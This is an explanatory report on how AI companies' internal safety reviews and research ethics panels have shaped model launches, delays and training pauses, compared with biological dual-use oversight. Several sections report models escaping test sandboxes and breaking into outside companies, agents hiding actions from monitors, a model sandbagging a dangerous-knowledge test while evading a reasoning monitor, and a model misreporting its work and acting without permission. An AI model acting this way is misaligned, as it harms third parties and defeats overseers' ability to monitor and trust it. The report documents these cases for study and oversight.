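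Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which has no veto. The company issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026, and it publishes a record of what changed each time, so outsiders can see when a rule has become weaker but can't prevent it. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so for now it relies mainly on the company's willingness. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, in November 2026 the company was considering another update to preserve human control over how it develops its most advanced models.

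## When have AI developers' review bodies changed a decision?

AI developers have added safeguards to several models as a precaution, delayed or restricted a few others, and refused to release one. They usually announce these decisions without mentioning a review body. The main exception is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which attributes a recommendation to the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

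| Outcome | Made public | Model | What the developer did | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards added | May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Launched it with "ASL-3" safeguards | The company |
| Safeguards added | July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Treated it as High for biology and chemistry | The company |
| Safeguards added | February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated it as High for cyberattacks | The company |
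| Release delayed and restricted | August and September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Rated it Critical for cyberattacks and limited access to those abilities | The company in its announcements; the SAG and leadership in the system card |
| Release delayed | September 2026 | A Meta Muse model | Put off the launch | The company |
| Training delayed | November 2026 | Anthropic's next model | Put off the start of training by at least six weeks | The chief executive |
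| Release refused | September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped a launch planned for October | The company |

To show that a review changed a decision, we would need to know what the company planned beforehand and what the reviewers advised. The advice is almost never public, although the plan sometimes is. For example, the planned launch month for GPT-6.1 Astra and the planned training start date for Anthropic's next model were both public.

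### Precautionary ratings

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it launched Claude Opus 4. The levels were a scale in earlier versions of the company's safety framework. Level 3 called for better protection against theft of the model and against its use to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

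OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a computer. It applied the safeguards for High biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since then.

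A precautionary rating avoids the trouble HHS had with "reasonably anticipated", because nobody has to show that a model is dangerous before the stricter rules apply. It is also less of a burden on a developer than a referral to the P3CO panel was on a virologist, since the developer can still sell the model.

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer in its biology tests, because a model trained to refuse might know the answer anyway. This precaution can decide the result of a test. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, where the warning level was 80 per cent, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent without the adjustment and 90 per cent with it. Astra exceeded the warning level on three of the four tests for High capability, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards.

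These ratings affected the products, but they are weak evidence that reviewers changed anyone's mind. All three models in the table launched with their safeguards in place, so staff had presumably been preparing those safeguards for some time, and the final review may only have confirmed the plan.

Doubt doesn't always lead to the stricter rating, either. In November 2026, Anthropic was uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold for automated research, but did not treat it as having done so. Similar doubt about Opus 4 had been enough for Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards.

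### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the conclusion to expert assessments and to internal evaluations from the previous few days. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

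OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. A model qualifies for this rating if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI chose the higher rating, though the evidence left some room for argument. Its own experts had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully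 hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result to argue for the lower rating.

Astra went on sale on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow within days. The release was therefore broad, but OpenAI placed a lasting restriction on what most customers could do with the model. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 per cent of requests to show that a software flaw could be exploited, compared with 92 per cent for the version for vetted security staff.

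The system card links the SAG to the decision to launch. Staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, which informed the SAG's recommendation and the leadership's conclusion that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's announcements about the delay, the pauses and the Critical rating use only "we", so they don't show whether the SAG asked for any of them.

The SAG also had to rely on tests that a model might be able to manipulate. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide what it was doing. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing this unprompted, though it had no evidence that Astra had done so. The UK's AI Security Institute was also studying whether Astra could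 evade monitoring, but could not complete part of its testing. The public can't see how the SAG weighed this because OpenAI keeps the full report on safeguards internal, saying that some of the details could help attackers.

### The release OpenAI refused

On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of Wall Street Journal reporting, says the company had planned to launch the model within days or weeks. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse than GPT-6 Astra at telling users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also acted without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

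Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its limits (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Nobody has publicly credited the SAG with this decision. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns, and the other reports credit the company. The SAG may have advised against the launch, since OpenAI expects its safeguards for Critical models to cover a model's own unauthorised actions as well as misuse. Managers may instead have dropped the model before the SAG gave any advice. That would resemble a virologist withdrawing a proposal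 before her funder referred it for review.

The refusal applied to public release. Jain said OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe too, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It is unclear whether staff could still use GPT-6.1 Astra in their own work. If they could, the decision did little to prevent another accident like the one in July, when a model that only OpenAI's researchers could use broke into another company's systems.

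OpenAI announced the refusal one day before its annual conference for software developers, which it has often used to present new models. But GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than four weeks, OpenAI had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and others were due soon. So OpenAI gave up an upgrade, and might find it harder to refuse a model when it has nothing else to sell.

### Delays at Meta and Anthropic

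Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He was suggesting at the time that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so he had a reason to present the delay as proof that companies can manage the risk themselves. We don't know which group at Meta raised the concerns or what it asked for, so we can't say whether a review body was involved.

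Anthropic's delay in November came at an earlier stage of development than any of OpenAI's. The company postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Dario Amodei announced the delay in an essay and said no security incident had prompted it. He said he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

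News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. The summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delayed release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a delayed start to pretraining. The pretraining delay is better documented, because several outlets give the same original and revised start dates.

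Along with the delay, Anthropic reassigned staff to safety and security projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If Anthropic had only wanted good publicity, it could have announced a delay without moving so many people, though investors did welcome the news and the shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day.

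Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make such decisions together. The news reports credit the chief executive, Dario Amodei, with the delay and don't mention the officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei may have followed their advice, but the delay could equally have been his own idea.

### Launches that allegedly avoided review

The best-known allegation of a bypass concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran together and which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times about a test that Microsoft had run in India in 2022. He said he had heard that Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into the Bing search engine for the test without the board's approval. According to him, the board found out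 from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version of Bing more widely.

A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Kokotajlo's account of how the board reacted is second-hand, but Microsoft's correction supports his main point. The board depended on the companies to tell it about a test, much as the P3CO panel depended on NIAID to refer a project.

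In 2026 the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the rules in its own framework by launching GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that it had promised for models rated High for cyberattacks. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It said it had concluded from tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

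If OpenAI's account is right, the SAG considered the question, and its answer meant the launch needed fewer safeguards. That judgement may have been technically sound, but OpenAI wrote the ambiguous rule, interpreted it and appointed the group that applied it, so no one involved in the launch could give the Midas Project an independent ruling.

Critics also objected that OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none covering the more powerful Pro version. OpenAI may have reviewed GPT-5.4 Pro internally, but without a card, outsiders could not tell whether it had.

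### Had anyone reviewed the tests that went wrong?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack when they escaped from their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own, which KTVU lists:

- **Anthropic** checked 141,000 past test runs and announced on July 30 that its models had broken into three organisations.
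- **Meta** said on August 5 that a Muse model had reached the internet and broken into another company's systems. It blamed a mistake in the set-up of a test by Irregular, the company that also tested Astra for OpenAI.
- **Google** reported on September 18 that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a test of its hacking skills. It did so after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

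OpenAI has published the most about what went wrong, and its account suggests that the July tests had not gone through anything like a launch review. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, with reduced safeguards. The company had not planned a launch that would have sent this model to the SAG. Its framework also required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and it gave no model that rating until September.

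The safeguards on OpenAI's public products might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that they would have detected what the models were doing. Launch reviews had helped make those products safer, but staff could still test a similar model without the same safeguards.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also not been monitoring every training and test run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest, such as its own staff's use of new models.

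A review before the July tests might not have been enough, because the models' behaviour changed over time. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI traced the change back to May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were getting out of their test environments. Someone needed to send those surprising results to a group with the power to stop the tests. HHS's framework had the same gap when the Wuhan experiment produced unexpected growth.

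Most of what is known about these missed signs comes from OpenAI. It asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, for an independent analysis, but only of events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack and the days before it, but not May or June, when a review could have made a difference.

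Anthropic's figures suggest that reading a sample of test results would not have helped much. If each of its three break-ins happened in a single run, one run in 47,000 included a break-in. But Meta's mistake was in the set-up, which a reviewer can check before a test begins. University biosafety committees do this when they ask whether a laboratory's containment matches the pathogen. Anthropic's policy doesn't require an equivalent check.

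### Pauses in training and testing

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case which work could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

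OpenAI introduced a faster way to stop a dangerous run. It now requires automated monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

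These rules give on-call staff the power to stop a run, which makes sense because no committee could meet within an hour. OpenAI also added a requirement that a new model pass an alignment test before staff can start using it. Its use is then restricted for a period before it becomes widely available inside the company. That closes part of the gap between a launch review and internal deployment, at least for Astra and similar models.

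The new controls did not prevent another escape in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some of them escaped and reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed training on October 1.

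Outsiders learned of the restart three weeks later, and they still can't fully judge whether it was safe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its products' protections, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

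Both pauses delayed OpenAI's most important work, so they are better evidence of restraint than a precautionary rating at launch. But OpenAI acted after its models had escaped, so the pauses are poor evidence that internal review works. The restrictions on Astra in August and Anthropic's delay in November are more encouraging on this point, because neither company was responding to an accident involving the model it held back.

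### Meetings, votes and rejected advice

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how often its reviewers meet, whether or how they vote, or how often executives reject their advice. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell if OpenAI's leaders had overruled its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to launch a model on time, or if the SAG had persuaded them to delay a model before they announced a date.

OpenAI launched at least seven models in 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. Adding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it publicly refused to launch, gives a rough rate of one refusal in eight. This leaves out any model that OpenAI dropped quietly, and it counts the company's decisions, which may not match the SAG's advice. The P3CO panel's record has only four cases, but HHS publishes what the panel recommended in each.

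## Who reviews dual-use AI research that is not a product launch?

A launch review covers a company's own models. It does not apply to a university team that publishes a paper, code, a dataset or a small specialised model, even if someone could misuse the work as soon as it goes online. A funder can review such work before it starts, as Stanford University has tried, and a conference can review it when researchers submit it for publication, as the large AI conferences have tried.

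### Why university ethics boards rarely see this work

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) explains why most AI research never reaches a university's institutional review board (IRB). The Common Rule applies to research about human subjects, and boards such as Stanford's don't count a study of an algorithm as that kind of research. Even when a project involves participants, the board isn't supposed to weigh long-range effects such as misuse. It could check that volunteers had agreed to let a team record their faces, but not ask whether a police state might use the resulting software.

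The limit exists because a board that considered every possible consequence could obstruct a great deal of harmless work. Almost any research could harm someone eventually, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page. Since 2013, Microsoft Research has had a broader ethics programme that also considers effects on communities and societies. Bernstein and colleagues call that approach unfortunately rare.

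### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Bernstein and his colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 with an AI institute at Stanford that awards research grants. Every applicant had to submit a short statement of the project's risks to society and what the team would do about them. The institute sent the proposals it wanted to fund to the ESR's panel and released no money until the panel had finished its review. As with a launch review, the process did not depend on someone deciding to refer a project.

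Panel members came from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two of them read each proposal and scored their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then met to discuss the most worrying proposals and asked some applicants to respond. It could recommend against funding, but the institute made the final decision. In early statements, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the ESR began requiring them to describe specific precautions.

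In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the 35 seed grants (small awards for early ideas), or 39 per cent of the total. Three seed grants went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

Some of the concessions the panel won were modest. One team was working on noninvasive stress sensing in the workplace, and the panel asked which design features would guard against surveillance by employers or repressive governments. The researchers addressed data protection but not what might happen once a company sold the product. The panel accepted their promise to explain the privacy features in every paper. Another team said that authoritarian states might use its satellite-imaging models for surveillance, but argued that such states already had the data to build their own. Panel members replied that naming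 a misuse doesn't prevent it, but let the project through without requiring an answer.

In a survey that reached 23 of the 35 seed projects, 58 per cent of respondents said the review process had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, and Stanford University gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the first figure. Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change the process had led to, and two of those changes were significant. One team was considering making privacy its main research question. Only one of the four described a change in how the project dealt with dual use. Another researcher said the panel's advice might have helped if the team hadn't already collected its data.

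The people who designed the ESR also evaluated it, and they had no measure of what researchers would have done without it. Some applicants had chosen the grant programme because it included the review. But the panel did raise issues that applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that it passed without asking for a response.

Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, reports that by November 2024 the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Misuse had come up as a risk in 61 per cent of the institute's projects. In the first year, researchers had raised dual use in ten of 35 seed projects and the panel had added it in eight more, about half in all. The increase may reflect more capable technology, or reviewers who had become better at looking for misuse. Stanford HAI did not give updated figures for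 how many proposals were sent back or how many researchers changed their plans.

In one of these later cases, a team planned to build software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing its statement that someone could use it to find poisons. The panel thought the team's precautions were too weak. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and came back to the ESR for help. The ESR then began developing a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The concern was realistic, because other researchers had taken only hours to turn a drug-discovery model into one that listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules.

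Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call still required an ESR statement, so the process has continued past its pilot. Its reach depends on which funders take part, and a Stanford researcher with funding from elsewhere may never encounter the panel. In 2024 Stanford HAI urged the National Science Foundation to ask applicants about possible harm to society as well as benefits. It suggested adding one or two reviewers to existing panels, which would probably take less time than creating a separate process.

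### Ethics flags at AI conferences

NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, introduced ethics review in 2020. Technical reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Ethics reviewers then consider whether the concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough to address it. NeurIPS guidance gives misuse of autonomous weapons and deepfakes as examples of such concerns.

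A flag, like a referral in biology, depends on someone noticing the risk. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, report that reviewers flagged some papers unnecessarily and missed others. Of 419 flagged papers in the main track, 115 came without a category of concern. The chairs checked those by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103. The chairs also searched for papers that reviewers had missed, using keywords for topics such as surveillance and facial recognition, which might not have found a paper on toxic chemicals.

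The most recent full count appears to be for 2023, when reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 papers, or 3.77 per cent (NeurIPS, 2023). They flagged only 76 of the 12,345 main-track papers (0.6 per cent) for inappropriate applications and impact, the category closest to dual use. By comparison, misuse came up in 61 per cent of Stanford projects. The two figures measure different things, since conference reviewers flag a paper only if it seems to have a problem, while Stanford asks everyone about risks. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many papers with some potential for misuse never reach an ethics reviewer.

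The number of papers has also grown. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If reviewers had flagged them at the 2023 main-track rate, ethics reviewers would have had about 690 papers to read.

Very few papers fail on ethical grounds:

| Conference | Papers given ethics review | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
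| NeurIPS 2021 | Total not given here | One rejected, a few accepted on conditions |
| NeurIPS 2022, datasets track | 81 flagged, 31 with confirmed problems | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four |
| ACL 2024 | 56 | Ethics committee recommended rejecting four |

NeurIPS made the decision in 2021 after its ethics and programme chairs discussed the most serious cases. In 2022, the ethics chairs could only advise, and the datasets track's organisers decided. NeurIPS did not publish the number of rejections with its 2023 count.

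Authors could receive reviews before deciding whether to submit a paper to ACL, the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) show that only one of the four papers recommended for rejection was then submitted, and the conference rejected it. Seven papers with serious problems were also submitted. The conference accepted three of them after considering the authors' responses and the advice of senior area chairs, and rejected the other four, though possibly for scientific reasons.

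A low rejection rate is partly what the organisers intended. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that ethics reviews were meant to inform and educate, not to punish. Some participants in 2022 were unsure whether an ethical problem alone could justify rejecting a technically sound paper. Whether authors change their work is a better test, but the evidence on that is discouraging. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) took ethics-flagged papers that authors had withdrawn, or that ICLR, another large conference, had rejected, and compared them with later public versions. Authors often revised their papers but rarely gave the flag as a reason for changing the direction of their research. By the time a paper was flagged, the experiments were usually finished, and the authors could submit it elsewhere.

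Conferences still leave much to the individual reviewer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) includes the 2026 review form for ICML, a third large conference. The ethics flag and the box for explaining it are both marked optional. The form has categories for discrimination, privacy, legal compliance and research integrity, but none that names weapons or dual use.

Outsiders can't easily check the results either. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* (Hyland and Moss, 2026), organisers did not publicly label flagged papers, and authors could choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of accepted papers. This protects authors from mistaken accusations, but the public may never see the reviews of rejected papers, which would be the most useful for judging the process.

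### Biological AI models

Developers train some AI models on DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Scientists use these models to design drugs and vaccines, but similar models might one day help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. A university biosafety committee reviews work with physical material, so it may have no reason to examine a model that exists only on a computer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks don't apply to a model that a university laboratory builds.

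The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a study of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent, about 11 tools, had any safeguards. The share that had a risk assessment may be higher, because a developer could have assessed a tool and decided that it needed no safeguards. But a developer who had found a serious risk would presumably have acted on it.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a larger search that found 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Analysts assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 61.5 per cent of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source, meaning anyone could download and modify them. The safety report gives the same percentage and says that 23 per cent of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential. If both describe the same study, the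 61.5 per cent figure is based on only about 13 tools, eight of them fully open source.

The analysts also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. If developers generally restricted their riskiest tools, we would expect a correlation, although a weak one could be hard to detect among 57 tools.

Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all forms of life, is one of the exceptions. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later got around this precaution by training the model further on data from 110 harmful human viruses. The altered model had a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that could evade immunity.

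The developers had therefore considered misuse before release, but their precaution failed once other people could retrain the model. An outside reviewer could have asked in advance how hard it would be to restore the missing knowledge. The answer is much easier to act on before release, because a developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Computational research under the July 2026 policy

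The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 prohibits purely computational research only when it involves an "entity of concern". This means research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. Otherwise, a scientist may use federal money to build biological models, or even to design new forms of a biological agent with them.

The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of such work, and doing so would count as dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers have used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. If a team proposed to do the same with a virus that infects people, the computer work alone would not be prohibited, but the plan to build the virus could bring the proposal under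 the policy.

There is a good case for drawing the line there. A design on a computer can't infect anyone, and Chan and colleagues write that nobody has yet published a study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. They describe DNA synthesis, the step that turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, as a critical control point. The drawback is that by the time a laboratory applies to build something, the model and the design may both be public, and someone else could build it without applying for federal money.

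Under the White House's new high-risk life sciences policy, OSTP will convene a group from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where AI and biology meet, but the policy gives this group no power to review a particular model or stop its release. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the role in stronger terms, reporting that a new oversight body will review how scientists develop and use AI in biology.

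### Review inside AI companies

Companies also do research that never becomes a product, and some review it internally. Luccioni and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Microsoft and DeepMind had started ethics reviews to help decide which projects to approve, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. At Microsoft, this was presumably a later effort, because its research ethics programme began seven years before NeurIPS introduced ethics review.

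Approving a project is different from approving a paper about it. A company might reasonably let its staff study how a model could be misused, then decide to leave some details out of the paper. It might also hold back the same details because a competitor could use them.

Companies' safety and commercial motives for withholding research are hard to separate. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins to attach to chosen targets. This keeps the model from rivals as well as from people who might misuse it. The details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards might likewise interest both competitors and attackers. Counting withheld papers and models would not show which concern came first. To learn that, outsiders would need to see the reasons that reviewers gave at the time.

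## Does rare use mean that review has failed?

A low caseload does not by itself show that a review body has failed, because at least five things could cause it. Dangerous projects may be rare. Researchers may drop or redesign them because they expect a review. The rules may exclude them. People may not recognise them, or may recognise them and have reasons to keep quiet. More than one of these can be true at once, but each leads us to expect something different:

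| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Dangerous projects are rare | Independent experts read projects that nobody referred and find almost none that worry them |
| The prospect of review changes projects | Early drafts contain riskier experiments than the versions that go ahead |
| Definitions exclude dangerous work | Experts find worrying projects that fall outside the rules |
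| People fail to recognise it | Experts find projects that meet the definition, and the researchers are surprised |
| People have reasons not to report it | Referrals rise when delays shrink or penalties grow, although the rules and the training stay the same |

Hardly anyone has looked for these signs directly. The evidence comes mostly from surveys and from counts that journals and funders made for other purposes.

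### Are dangerous projects simply rare?

Counts of research flagged as dual-use are low almost everywhere. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gathers figures from journals and funders. Nature's publishing group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds. Low counts at several organisations make a fault in any one of them a less likely explanation, but editors and grant reviewers are mostly scientists, so they could all be overlooking the same risks.

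An NIH count from early 2012 is better evidence, because it appears to cover projects with dangerous pathogens whether or not anyone had raised a concern. NIH was funding 381 such projects at outside institutions and running 404 in its own laboratories. It classed ten of the outside projects (2.6 per cent) as DURC and none of its own. That supports the view that DURC is uncommon even among projects on dangerous pathogens. The difference between ten and none is odd, though, and may mean that NIH's own scientists were doing safer work or that NIH judged them more leniently.

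Scientists' accounts of their own work suggest that risky experiments are more common than the journals' figures imply. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey* reports that 82 of 1,376 active researchers (6 per cent), all members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, said in 2007 that their current work fell into one of seven categories of experiment much like those in the later DURC policy. That is more than a hundred times Nature's rate of 0.04 per cent. The survey counted researchers rather than papers, only about 16 per cent of those invited completed it, and an experiment in one of the categories may be harmless. Even so, the rarity of risky experiments alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

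Rappert adds that the United States spent billions more on biodefence research after 2001, much of it on work likely to raise concern, yet reviewers still flagged very little.

Rarity wouldn't prove that review works, either. Break-ins were very rare in Anthropic's past test runs, but the company's precautions still failed to prevent them.

### Do researchers drop or change risky work?

Some scientists change their research without a formal review, and a count of reviews misses these changes. In the National Academies survey, 260 of 1,744 scientists (15 per cent) said they had changed their research because they feared that someone might use it for bioterrorism. Most often, they had limited what they told others about it. But 69 had decided against a specific experiment, 58 had chosen not to seek funding for a project, and 49 had left an area of research.

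This surprised people who worked on the subject. When organisers of a 2008 biosecurity meeting in Budapest asked 59 participants how many American life scientists had taken such steps, 43 guessed fewer than ten.

Review bodies deserve little credit for these decisions, because the first federal DURC policy was still five years away. The scientists seem to have acted on their own judgement, as did the researchers who found a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013. No treatment for it existed, so those researchers consulted federal agencies, then agreed with a journal to publish their findings but withhold the genetic sequence until someone had developed an antitoxin.

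Some evidence suggests that rules deter research too. The National Academies describe an earlier survey in which all 28 scientists who responded had dropped at least one project because of the new select agent regulations. The sample was small, and scientists with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The National Academies also mention applicants who withdrew a proposal after NIH's scientific reviewers raised dual-use concerns, and that project would not appear in any count of refusals.

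*Pathogen Security* describes an attempt to measure how the select agent rules affected research output. After 2002, the number of papers per million dollars of funding fell from 17 to 3 for the anthrax bacterium and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. The number also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover, so something other than the rules was also raising costs. Total output on anthrax and Ebola rose because funding had grown. The rules may have made this research more expensive, but the size of their effect can't be determined from these figures.

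Researchers also avoid review in fields unrelated to weapons. In *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, a British survey about approvals for health services research, 75 respondents said the process had changed or deterred research. Some avoided studies involving contact with patients because those needed ethical approval. Presumably they expected approval to take too long, rather than thinking their studies were dangerous. A virologist might likewise choose a safer experiment just to save time.

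### Excluded by the rules, or overlooked?

The evidence that definitions leave out dangerous work is the most direct, because anyone can read them. The National Academies' *Policies governing dual use research in the life sciences are fragmented* (2017) concluded that the policies' focus on 15 agents and seven types of experiment missed biosecurity concerns in areas such as synthetic biology and gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. It also found that the policies sometimes held back research that didn't need oversight.

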